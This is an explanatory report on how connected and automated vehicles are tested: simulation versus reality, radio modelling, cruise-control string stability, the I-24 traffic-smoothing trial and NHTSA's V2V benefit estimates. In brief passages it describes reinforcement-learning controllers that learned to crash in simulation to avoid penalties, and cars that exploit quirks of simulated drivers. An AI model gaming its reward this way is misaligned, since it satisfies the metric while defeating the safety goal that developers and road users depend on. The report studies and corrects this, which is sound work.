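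Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, although it overreacted in about 80 percent of them. It failed 8 of the 14 skills, and hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user in 79 percent of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. Because Liu and colleagues deliberately included more hard cases, these percentages do not show how often such collisions would happen on the road. The tests use only two numbers from each recorded cut-in. These are enough to set up a realistic conflict, but they leave out any third vehicle that limited what the driver could do.

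The Michigan researchers have also extended dense learning from testing cars to training them. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on simulated near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in the simulations, and the software can learn from them how to escape danger. A developer who trains a car in such traffic should evaluate it in different traffic, because the car may have learned to exploit quirks in how the simulated drivers behave.

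V2V warnings are harder to test with accelerated evaluation than Autoware was. An error in the traffic model could easily be larger than the 3 to 4 percent reduction in deaths that NHTSA expected. Running the same traffic with and without the warning would cancel some of the error, but not an error in modeling how drivers respond to the warning. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of the surrounding vehicles. A test of intersection movement assist would also have to include blocked views and lost messages in the natural probabilities p(x). Researchers could make lost messages more common in the test, but correcting for that change would require measurements of how often messages fail at real junctions where drivers cannot see each other.

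## Controlled tests with real vehicles and radios

Researchers can correct a simulated test of a V2V warning for lost messages only if they know how often real messages fail. More generally, the best check on a simulation is to run the same test with real equipment and compare the results. Researchers have done this for radios on a crowded channel and for lines of cars using adaptive cruise control. The closest equivalent for traffic on a whole motorway is a 2022 experiment with 100 cars near Nashville.

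### Four hundred radios on a test track

The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a carmakers' research consortium, ran the radio tests with the US Department of Transportation. In the first phase, up to 200 vehicles with radios on their roofs drove set routes. In the second, 400 radios stood on 66 carts along both sides of a straight 1,200-metre track, and in most trials four vehicles drove between them at 40 km/h. This layout represents a traffic jam beside a moving carpool lane. *Experience* (Cheng, Rostami and Gruteser, 2016), a paper from Rutgers University's wireless laboratory, WINLAB, mainly simulates the second phase, which had the more crowded channel.

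By default, each radio sent ten messages a second. A typical message of 316 bytes takes 0.42 milliseconds to send at 6 megabits a second, so if all 400 radios were in range of one another, they would need

400 × 10 × 0.00042 = 1.7 seconds of airtime per second

Radios check that the channel is free before they transmit, but with this much demand some messages still overlap and are lost. More than 88 percent of the radios measured the channel as busy over 75 percent of the time on average. In Arockiasamy and Vinel's simulation of German motorways, the peak was 8 percent.

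### What the radio simulation had to include

Cheng and colleagues used ns-3, an open-source simulator of data networks, and moved the simulated radios according to GPS recordings from the field. By default, ns-3 calculates each new position from the previous simulated position and the recorded speed, so errors accumulate. They therefore reset each vehicle to its recorded position at every update.

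They then had to model how signals weaken with distance. The simplest common formula, in decibels, is

received power = transmitted power + A − 10 × B × log₁₀(distance)

With B = 2, doubling the distance weakens the signal by 6 decibels, to a quarter of its power. A single pair of values for A and B did not fit both short and long distances, partly because receivers record signal strength only for messages they decode. This makes distant signals look stronger than they are. Cheng and colleagues therefore used separate models below and above 250 metres. The short-range model includes the signal's reflection from the ground, which partly cancels the direct signal at about 100 metres.

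This reflection was strong on the open track, but car bodies blocked it in tests with closely spaced vehicles. Cheng and colleagues considered the plain formula a good fit for those tests. A simulation that copied the track's settings could therefore wrongly show a weak signal at 100 metres in closely spaced traffic.

The receiver model needed an even larger correction. A radio decoding a weak message can drop it and switch to a strong one that arrives in the meantime, a behavior called frame capture. The radios in the field test did this, but the default ns-3 receiver did not. Cheng and colleagues also replaced fixed decoding thresholds with probabilities, because messages near a threshold get through only some of the time.

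They measured the match on each link between two radios as

accuracy = 1 − |simulated loss − measured loss| / measured loss

where loss is the share of messages that fail. The table shows the average accuracy with the default receiver.

| Model of signal strength | Default settings | Settings fitted to the field test |
|---|---|---|
| One formula for all distances | 15% | 40% |
| Separate formulas for short and long distances | 27% | 48% |
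| Ground reflection at short range, formula beyond | 31% | 59% |

Fitting the simplest model to the field data improved accuracy more than switching to the most detailed model with its default settings. The detailed model reached 88 percent accuracy when it also used the new receiver. On links shorter than 100 metres, which matter most for many collision warnings, accuracy was 2 percent without frame capture, 76 percent with it, and 87 percent when the model also used probabilities. The extra detail increased the time needed to simulate 260 seconds only from 48 to 57 minutes.

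### How good is 88 percent?

A simulation with 88 percent accuracy can still be misleading about how often a warning fails. If a link loses 50 percent of its messages, a simulated loss of 44 percent counts as 88 percent accurate. Suppose a warning fails when five messages in a row are lost, and that losses are independent. The real failure rate is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, and the simulated one is 0.44⁵, or 1.6 percent, so the simulation would predict only about half of the failures. Accuracy also varied between links. In the best version, about 78 percent of links had a simulated loss within 10 percentage points of the measured one, but the largest error was about 43 points.

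Cheng and colleagues also fitted the models to the same field test they used to measure accuracy, and adjusted part of the receiver model to improve the match. The 88 percent therefore measures how closely ns-3 can reproduce this test after calibration, and accuracy at a new site could be lower. The researchers expect the signal model to suit other open roads and the receiver model radios with the same chip. The track had no buildings, so the test provides no evidence about blind junctions, where the Safety Pilot measurements showed much heavier losses.

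The comparison also exposed mistakes in both the simulator and the field test. Cheng and colleagues found that ns-3 miscalculated the waiting time before a transmission, and they reported the error to its developers. The field team had tried to represent up to 2,000 vehicles by making the 400 radios send up to 50 messages a second each. A simulation with 2,000 separate vehicles showed that this substitution worked up to 30 messages a second, equivalent to 1,200 vehicles. At 40 or more, messages queued inside the radios, which would not happen if each vehicle had its own radio.

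### String stability in numbers

In a string-stable line of cars, changes in speed shrink from each car to the next. Suppose the first car in a line travelling at 50 mph briefly slows by 6 mph. If each follower slows by 90 percent as much as the car ahead, the seventh follower slows by

6 × 0.9⁷ = 2.9 mph

If each slows by 120 percent as much, the seventh slows by

6 × 1.2⁷ = 21.5 mph

The second line is unstable, even though each driver sees only slightly stronger braking than the driver ahead.

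### Tests of production cruise control

Many theoretical and simulation studies had predicted that adaptive cruise control would make traffic smoother. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested this with seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set patterns of speeds while the test car followed with its cruise control on. Using data from over 1,200 miles of driving, the researchers fitted this rule to each car:

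acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

Here T is the time gap the car tries to keep. The rule is the simple cooperative controller introduced earlier, but without its radio term. The fitted version also includes a delay in sensing the gap and the leader's speed.

If that delay is ignored, the rule makes a line of identical cars string stable only when

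k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

At its shortest gap setting, Vehicle A has a k₁ of 0.052, a k₂ of 0.338 and a T of 0.82 seconds, so the left side is only 0.59. None of the seven cars reaches 0.9 at either its shortest or longest setting, and a sensing delay makes stability harder to achieve. Gunter and colleagues included the delay and found every car unstable at both settings.

They then tested a real line of seven Vehicle A cars at the shortest setting, behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, so its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown went from 6 mph to at least 25 mph, growing by an average of about 23 percent per car.

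When Gunter and colleagues simulated the same test with the fitted rule, the last car slowed only to just under 34 mph, so the slowdown grew by about 15 percent per car. Yet with a single follower, the rule had matched Vehicle A's speed to within 0.1 to 0.4 m/s on average, depending on the test. Errors that look negligible for one car can add up along a line, so a model fitted to pairs of cars also needs a test on a longer line.

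Earlier simulations by Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, were more encouraging. They fitted a model to a 2015 luxury electric car and found it string unstable, but moderately long simulated lines of these cars still damped some disturbances. Both results can be right, because an unstable line amplifies some disturbances and damps others.

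The seven-car line is direct evidence about only one model at one setting, and the cars are now several years old. Gunter and colleagues also did not compare the cars with human drivers, who amplify disturbances too. A string-unstable cruise control could still make traffic smoother if human drivers would have amplified disturbances more. Some of the longer simulated lines ended in collisions, but these are weak evidence of danger because the simulation left out the cars' automatic emergency braking.

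### What the radio term changes

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds the radio term, k₃ times the leader's acceleration. If k₃ is at most 1 and there are no delays, the condition for string stability becomes

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2 × (1 − k₃)

With k₃ = 0.75, the requirement falls from 2 to 0.5, which Vehicle A's 0.59 would satisfy. The controller would also have to reduce Vehicle A's fitted sensing delay of 0.95 seconds, which is long enough to cancel this benefit. When messages stop arriving, the radio term disappears and the requirement returns to 2. A simulation with perfect radio reception could therefore show a stable line of cars that would be unstable on a road with heavy message loss.

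Gunter and colleagues credit earlier experiments by Milanés and Shladover with showing how to design a string-stable connected cruise control. No production car offered this kind of connection when Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2019. A simulation that compares cooperative cruise control with an idealised, string-stable version of ordinary cruise control will tend to understate the benefit of the radio connection.

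### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Unstable following produces stop-and-go waves, in which drivers repeatedly brake and speed up without any obstruction ahead. The CIRCLES project, a group of universities working with carmakers, tried to damp these waves by controlling a small share of the cars. Some of its researchers had already tested the idea on a 260-metre circular track with 21 or 22 cars, one of them controlled (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), fuel use fell by 43 percent and heavy braking by 98 percent.

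The ring made the effect easy to detect. The researchers could record every car's fuel use from its diagnostic port and compare traffic before and after they activated the controller. But a wave on a ring keeps coming back to the controlled car, which can damp it a little more each time. On a motorway, a wave passes the car once and continues upstream, and drivers can also change lanes.

The motorway test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, during the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 100 cars were controlled. Each car reported its speed and position every second to a central server over the mobile phone network, and the cars did not exchange V2V messages. The server combined these reports with commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old, and sent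 each car a target speed. On 97 of the cars, software followed the target by changing the set speed and gap of the factory cruise control.

### The simulated forecast

Project milestones published by the US Department of Energy required the control method to save energy in simulation before road tests could begin. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator used to train and evaluate the controller. In the simulator, a lead vehicle repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24. Groups of vehicles followed it in a single lane, each with one controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers used the intelligent driver model, with random variations that set off traffic waves.

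The first controllers were rewarded for saving energy and penalised for harsh acceleration, and during training they learned to crash in the simulation to avoid penalties. The researchers eliminated the crashes by changing the reward to count the whole group's energy use and adding limits on the gap.

The table compares simulated traffic with and without the controller that Jang and colleagues later used below 60 mph. For each measure, they report the better result from two ways of setting target speeds.

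| Simulated scenario | Fuel economy | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +8.2% | +14.7% | +8.7% |
| Stop-and-go wave | +23.0% | +2.8% | −2.1% |

In another simulation, based on congestion recorded on Interstate 24, controlling 4 percent of the cars raised fuel economy by 9.1 percent. Fuel economy is distance per unit of fuel, so a 23 percent gain means using 19 percent less fuel (1 − 1/1.23). The forecast fuel savings therefore range from about 8 to 19 percent.

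### The measured result

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. This is close to the upper end of the forecast, but the forecast covers all the traffic in the simulated lane, while the road result covers only traffic near the controlled cars, where the effect should be strongest.

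The road result also depends on a model. Cameras can record how other drivers move but not how much fuel they use, so the researchers estimated energy use from speed and road gradient. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) says that the project's evaluation "heavily relies" on the accuracy of these energy models. The project also used such models to reward the controller in training. If a model exaggerates the fuel saved by a certain way of driving, training will favor it, and the evaluation will count the same error as a saving. Fuel measurements from some of the cars behind would provide an independent check.

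The most direct evidence of smoother traffic comes from a single car. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed a Toyota RAV4 between 8 and 9 am on the Wednesday of the test. Its software, unlike most of the fleet's, controlled acceleration directly. At each moment, it calculated one acceleration to keep a safe gap, another to reach a target speed and a third to anticipate the vehicle ahead, then used the lowest. The safe-gap calculation is essentially Krauß's formula with an extra safety distance and no reaction time.

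Over the 1.4 kilometres behind this car, the variance in speed was 50 percent lower than in front of it. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical change in speed fell by only about 29 percent, although Hayat and colleagues describe the result as cutting the oscillations in half. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres of the car, and the oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind it.

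This range suggests that the simulation had too many controlled cars. At an assumed density of 50 vehicles per mile in each lane, 600 metres contains about 19 vehicles. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel* (2022) gives a similar figure of 20 vehicles that one car could influence. In the simulation, each controlled car had 24 followers, so most of them could benefit. Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3 percent of the real traffic to be controlled. At 2 percent, there are 49 other vehicles for each controlled car, and about 30 of them would be out of range.

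The road tests also exposed faults unrelated to how the surrounding traffic moved. The RAV4's front sensor lost the car ahead several times, which could make the controller greatly overestimate the gap. In other cars, the software was meant to operate only westbound and used GPS to check the direction of travel. In practice drives before the test week, small GPS errors made stationary cars appear to be travelling eastbound. A simulation that gives the controller the correct gap and position would not reveal either fault.

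### What a single road can show

Anyone who compares the test week with an ordinary week has to allow for how much traffic varies from day to day. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) lists average speeds on the same stretch for six weekdays between 22 November and 2 December 2022, after the test had ended. They range from 27.3 to 38.5 mph, with a mean of 32.7 and a standard deviation of 5.1. If days vary independently, the difference between two five-day averages has a standard error of

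5.1 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 3.2 mph

The largest simulated gain in speed, 8.7 percent, would be 2.8 mph on this road, less than the typical random difference between two weeks. Researchers would need about 50 days with the controlled cars and 50 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. The cameras can provide data for the days without the controlled cars, and *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of peak traffic from 2024, but the controlled cars drove for only one week.

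Hayat and colleagues avoided most of this variation by comparing traffic in front of and behind the same car at about the same time. However, waves grow and fade without intervention, so traffic behind an ordinary car will sometimes be calmer than traffic ahead of it. Since the cameras record nearly every vehicle, an analyst can calculate the same ratio for thousands of ordinary cars. The RAV4's result would be unremarkable if the variance were halved behind one in four of them, but it would be strong evidence that the controller worked if this happened behind only one in a thousand.

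A fleet test could make a similar comparison by switching all the controllers on and off at random each morning. Weather and demand would then affect both conditions about equally. The researchers would have to leave a gap after each switch, because traffic takes time to respond. This design could reveal an average effect on this road much sooner than comparing whole weeks. It could not show that the same cars would help on a road with different junctions or drivers. It would also provide little evidence about crashes, because smoother speeds are only a surrogate for safety.

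### When do simulated and physical tests agree?

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 search results for their mapping of the reality gap. Of these, 132 included a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes, such as collisions or time to collision, and only three concerned the accuracy of simulated communication.

The last figure undercounts research on radio simulation because the search covered only publications since 2018 that mentioned automated driving or driver assistance in the title, abstract or keywords. This excluded the 2016 radio study by Cheng and colleagues. The figure still suggests that research on the realism of automated driving tests rarely considers the radio.

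Many of the 132 direct comparisons looked at camera images or the output of other sensors, while others looked at trajectories or braking. A close match between simulated and real camera images does not show that the simulated car would brake at the same moment as the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only 61 studies with measures from at least two of four groups (sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three with measures from all four.

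A simulation that closely matches a real car's behaviour can still give a different test result near the limit of what the car can do. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s detects an obstacle 15 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after 14.1 metres and passes the test. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the real car travels another 1.5 metres before slowing and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. If the obstacle were 30 metres away, the car would pass with or without the delay.

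Researchers can use real data in a study without testing the study's conclusions against it. For example, they may build a simulation from recorded traffic and then evaluate it only against other simulations. They can use recorded images to test whether software detects a pedestrian, but not what happens once the car brakes. A physical test provides evidence only for the conditions and components that the researchers compared. A test with a real car and virtual traffic, for example, involves real brakes but simulated reactions from other drivers.

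To find out whether the verdicts agree, researchers need to run matching tests in both settings and count all four possible outcomes. In this invented example, they run 100 pairs:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 4 |

The simulated and real tests give the same result in 94 of 100 pairs, but the simulation misses five of the nine real failures. Adding hundreds of easy tests that the car passes in both settings would raise the agreement rate without improving the simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that report the count for each combination of pass and fail in simulated and real tests, and that separate routine tests from those near the limit.

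How well a simulation agrees with a real test also depends on the question. In the cruise-control tests, Vehicle A was string unstable in both the fitted model and the real line of cars. But the real seventh car slowed enough for its cruise control to switch off, and the simulated one did not. A developer relying on that simulation would have wrongly concluded that drivers would not have to take over suddenly.

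## How the evidence is combined before deployment

Before it could require radios in new cars, NHTSA needed an estimate of how many crashes a V2V warning would prevent nationwide. None of the tests described so far can provide that estimate alone, so NHTSA combined crash records, field data, driver tests and simulation in one calculation.

### From a readiness report to a proposed rule

Harding, Powell and colleagues (2014), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, reviewed over a decade of the government's V2V research for NHTSA. The agency singled out two warnings: intersection movement assist, and left turn assist, which warns a driver against turning across the path of an oncoming car. According to the trade publication Insurance & Technology, NHTSA estimated that together they could prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes a year, though NHTSA (2014) called the estimate "very preliminary". The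 agency said it was considering a mandate because no carmaker has a reason to install a radio if there are no other cars to exchange messages with.

NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), which accompanied the proposed rule, gives a separate estimate for each year from 2021 to 2060. The range quoted earlier, 424,901 to 594,569 crashes, is for 2050, when almost 97 percent of cars would have the warnings.

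### The calculation

A full estimate needs four inputs:

crashes prevented = relevant crashes × chance that both vehicles are equipped × message success × warning effectiveness

NHTSA's own formula has no term for message success. The proposed rule would have limited lost messages to 10 percent, and the agency considered this enough for the warnings to work. Its other inputs for 2030 were:

| Input | Intersection movement assist | Left turn assist | Main source |
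|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes per year | 770,747 | 291,651 | crash records, 2010–2013 |
| Chance that both vehicles are equipped | 26.21% | 18.77% | sales forecasts and assumed adoption |
| Warning effectiveness | 43–56% | 37–63% | driver tests and simulation |
| Crashes prevented | 86,865–113,127 | 20,255–34,488 | product of the rows above |

For example, the low estimate for intersection movement assist is

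770,747 × 0.2621 × 0.43 = 86,865

The crash counts leave out crashes involving pedestrians, motorcycles, heavy vehicles or more than three vehicles. NHTSA also removed many crashes that involved alcohol, mechanical failure or skidding, because it assumed a warning would not have helped those drivers.

"Equipped" means something different for each warning. In 2030, NHTSA expected 55.8 percent of cars to have a radio and 33.7 percent to have the warning software as well. Intersection movement assist can prevent a crash if both cars have radios and at least one has the software, since either driver can stop. The chance of this is

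0.558² − (0.558 − 0.337)² = 0.26

Left turn assist requires the turning car to have the software and the other car to have a radio, so the chance that both are equipped is only 0.337 × 0.558 = 0.19.

### Where the effectiveness figures came from

For intersection movement assist, 144 people drove in a simulator towards a junction where a truck hid a car coming from the side. If they did nothing, they would crash in 3.3 seconds. Half of them received a warning. Their reaction times and braking then went into the Safety Impact Methodology, a Volpe Center program that simulates many conflicts with and without warnings. It also used field data from the Safety Pilot and an earlier trial with 108 drivers. NHTSA weighted the results by the speeds in its crash records.

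The agency compared the program's results with 50 real crashes in which both cars had recorded their speed and braking, and reported a very good match. But the match only weakly supports the estimated benefit, because the drivers in those crashes received no V2V warning.

The range of 43 to 56 percent mostly reflects a design choice rather than a margin of error. The low figure assumes that the system gives no warning when the approaching traffic is slower than 25 mph, and the high figure assumes a threshold of 10 mph. Both assume the same driver response.

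The evidence for left turn assist is much thinner, because NHTSA took its effectiveness directly from crashes in the driving simulator.

| Drivers who crashed | With warning | Without warning | NHTSA's effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning without stopping first | 1 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 75% |
| Stopping, then turning | 4 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 33% |

Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.35 and 0.72 by Fisher's exact test). When the two groups are pooled, 5 of 47 warned drivers crashed, compared with 10 of 47 unwarned drivers. Warned drivers crashed at half the rate, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 82 percent fewer crashes to 35 percent more. The oncoming car always travelled at about 45 mph, but NHTSA also applied the results to other speeds.

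NHTSA's range of 37 to 63 percent does not include this sampling error. The range reflects the same choice of speed threshold and an adjustment for turn signal use. The warning works only if the driver signals, and about 75 percent of drivers do, so NHTSA cut the low estimate by a quarter.

NHTSA also estimated how much intersection movement assist would reduce injuries in the crashes it didn't prevent, because the cars would collide at lower speeds. Its table shows a 100 percent reduction in severe injuries and no reduction in deaths. Both figures result from rounding small probabilities to three decimal places. Without the rounding, the agency's formulas give a reduction of about 18 percent in both.

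### Which input dominates the uncertainty

In the early years, the estimated benefit depends most on the chance that both vehicles are equipped. For intersection movement assist, NHTSA expected this chance to rise from 2.58 percent in 2025 to 26.21 percent in 2030 and 97.15 percent in 2050. A two-year delay would have reduced the 2030 benefit by 44 percent. If only a tenth of cars had the radio and software in 2030, the low estimate of crashes prevented would fall from 86,865 to about 3,300. Using the high effectiveness figure instead of the low one raises the benefit by only 30 percent.

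NHTSA assumed that regional differences would not affect the national rate. But the Safety Pilot showed that equipped cars meet more often when they are concentrated in certain places, so the early benefits could be larger than the agency's formula implies.

Once nearly every car is equipped, driver response and message success become the main uncertainties. If messages arrive in time in only 60 percent of the relevant conflicts, the low estimate for 2030 falls from 86,865 to 52,119. An average success rate measured on open roads would be the wrong figure here, because buildings block many messages at blind junctions. The inputs also depend on each other. A late message counts as delivered, but the warning is less effective because the driver has less time to brake.

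The number of relevant crashes could also change. NHTSA tested two hypothetical scenarios in which fully automated cars prevent every crash caused by driver error. Relevant crashes would fall by no more than 5 percent by 2030 and would halve by 2041 or 2046, depending on the scenario.

The required precision of the estimate depends on the decision. In 2014 dollars, NHTSA's lowest estimate of the benefit in 2060 is $54.7 billion, and its highest cost estimate is $4.7 billion. The benefits could therefore be less than a tenth as large and still cover that year's costs. In 2030, the lowest benefit is only 2.8 times the highest cost, and in 2025 the costs exceed the benefits. So weak evidence about drivers could support a mandate in the long run, if the radios became common and kept working.

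### Why the agency withdrew the rule

NHTSA abandoned its proposed V2V mandate because the Federal Communications Commission had changed the rules for the radio band it relied on, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2023). The commission had opened 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to unlicensed devices. It had also ordered a switch in much of the rest from DSRC, the Wi-Fi-like radio on which NHTSA had based its proposal, to a cellular technology called C-V2X. NHTSA still thought V2V held great promise, but said it would need significant further analysis to decide whether a standard was appropriate.

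The crash counts and driver tests remain relevant to a new radio, but the measurements of message loss may not. In 2016, NHTSA argued that its benefit estimates would apply to any technology that met the same performance requirements. Someone would have to test whether C-V2X meets those requirements in the smaller band. Without a mandate, the share of equipped cars also depends on what carmakers choose to install.

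### Replaying 89 real crashes

Researchers can also estimate effectiveness by checking whether a warning would have come in time in crashes that actually happened. The US Department of Transportation's *Connected vehicles with automated braking assist technology* summarises one such study of 89 crashes that investigators had examined at the scene in South Australia. The researchers reconstructed each vehicle's path and speed, then fed these into real V2V units in place of their GPS signals. The units exchanged ten messages a second. When a unit issued a warning, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the car had then braked.

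| Response to the warning | Avoided, braking at 0.4 g | Avoided, braking at 0.7 g | Average impact speed (0.4 g / 0.7 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes after 1.2 s | 37.1% | 57.3% | 35.2 / 21.6 km/h |
| Driver brakes after 0.7 s | 48.3% | 76.4% | 27.5 / 12.4 km/h |
| Car brakes automatically | 59.6% | 86.5% | 17.0 / 4.4 km/h |

In the real crashes, the average impact speed was 59.3 km/h. All six results use the same crashes and warning times, so the range from 37 to 86 percent comes entirely from assumptions about braking. At the average initial speed of 72.3 km/h, a driver who reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 0.4 g needs about 76 metres to stop, while a car that brakes immediately at 0.7 g needs 29 metres. With 89 crashes, the sampling error on the 37 percent result is about 10 percentage points either way, much less than the effect of the braking assumptions.

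NHTSA's estimate of 43 to 56 percent for intersection movement assist lies within the Australian study's range for human drivers, but the study does not independently confirm it. It covered several crash types and selected crashes that V2V had the potential to prevent, so its percentages cannot be applied to all crashes. The study also found that the units had particular difficulty with cars turning right across oncoming traffic. Australians drive on the left, so this is equivalent to the American left turn, for which NHTSA had the least evidence.

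Reconstructed crashes have realistic speeds and angles, which a simulated town may lack. But the units received reconstructed positions instead of real GPS signals, so the test could not show how GPS errors would affect the warnings. It also could not show how often the units would give needless warnings in the many encounters that end safely, or whether drivers would learn to ignore the warnings.

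### What a pilot can and cannot measure

Field trials can replace assumed responses with observed ones. After the Safety Pilot, the US Department of Transportation funded connected-vehicle pilots in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming. Trials on this scale are too small to count prevented crashes, as the Safety Pilot's own figures show. Its vehicles drove 34 million miles and made up about 2.5 percent of local traffic, so traffic as a whole covered about 1.4 billion miles. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, that gives about 2,600 reported crashes. About 19 percent of them, or 490, would be of the types that NHTSA's two warnings address. If equipped vehicles mixed evenly with the rest, the expected number of these crashes between two equipped vehicles would be

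490 × 0.025² = 0.3

A trial can more easily measure what drivers do after a warning. Some cars can record warnings without sounding them, and their drivers can serve as a comparison group. If 40 percent of drivers brake in time without a warning and 60 percent with one, a trial with about 95 conflicts in each group, all with different drivers, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result could replace the simulator data in NHTSA's calculation, but a trial of this size would not show whether quicker braking leads to fewer severe crashes.

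C2SMARTER, a transport research centre at New York University, argues for filling the gap with simulation. Its *Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation Framework for Connected Vehicle Applications* points out that a simulator can run the same traffic with and without the technology, which is impossible on a real street. It also calls calibration key to evaluating safety this way. For a city pilot, the simulation without warnings would have to reproduce the observed conflicts, and simulated drivers would have to respond to warnings as the drivers in the pilot did.

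### What current rules demand of simulation

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows manufacturers to use virtual tests as part of their case for the approval of a fully automated vehicle, but they must show that their simulation tools are credible. Besides how accurately the tools reproduce measurements, the assessment covers what they can do, whether their data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use them, and whether they suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

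*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. These requirements rely heavily on specified test scenarios. For instance, testers place a small object on a ramp just behind a curve, or move one into the car's path from a hidden position. Such scenarios can cover many of the important situations because the car stays in parking areas and drives no faster than 30 km/h. If the system uses information from outside the vehicle, the manufacturer must ensure that it is available and secure.

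UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules in June 2026. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that an automated driving system performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also use virtual tools that meet credibility criteria and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and later monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

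The binding regulation for vehicle approvals was still a draft in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Under the United Nations (2026) notification, dated 30 July, countries in the agreement have six months to object, and the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires virtual, track and road testing together.

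In the United States, NHTSA proposed a voluntary evaluation programme for automated vehicles in January 2025 and later withdrew it. None of these rules sets a standard for estimating how many crashes a V2V warning prevents when a human is driving.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Researchers disagree about where an evaluation should start. Some would start with simulation, because only a simulator can repeat the same dangerous situation thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Mo and colleagues would start with recorded encounters, because a simulator reproduces its designer's assumptions about where vehicles meet. Others use each kind of evidence for a different claim, as NHTSA did in its calculation and the UN rules do by requiring several kinds of test. This last approach is the most convincing for V2V because no single source can supply all the inputs, but it works only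 if each input comes from evidence suited to it.

The best evidence of radio range is a measurement with real radios at the kind of site where the warning has to work. NHTSA proposed a limit on message loss at 300 metres, which testers could check with equipment. Once researchers have fitted a simulation to measurements, it is useful for studying channels too crowded to reproduce on a test track.

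Evaluators need the actual V2V unit to test warning timing, because delays and position errors in the unit affect when the driver hears the warning. They can test it on a track or feed it data from reconstructed crashes. The test procedures also need checking. When NHTSA tested intersection movement assist on commercial vehicles, some warnings came so early that the agency could not fully evaluate the procedures. Recordings of ordinary traffic are better than track tests for counting needless warnings, because most encounters on a test track are staged conflicts.

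Until the technology is common, analysts have to combine sources to estimate crash reduction. Crash records can provide the number of relevant crashes, and comparisons of warned and unwarned drivers can show the effect of the warning. Simulation can estimate that effect at speeds and road layouts that the driver tests left out. After deployment, analysts can test the forecast directly against crash records, but they need to know whether both vehicles had working radios. Comparing all equipped cars with all unequipped ones would understate the warning's benefit while most other cars cannot yet trigger it.

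Evidence for traffic-wide effects, such as smoother flow on a motorway, has to come mostly from simulation, because nobody can equip half the cars in a region for an experiment. A simulation is credible if its vehicles move realistically from second to second and it predicts the result of a field trial that its developers did not use to tune it. A trial in which 2 percent of the cars are equipped can check the model at that share, but it provides much less support for a forecast at 50 percent, where equipped cars would often follow one another.
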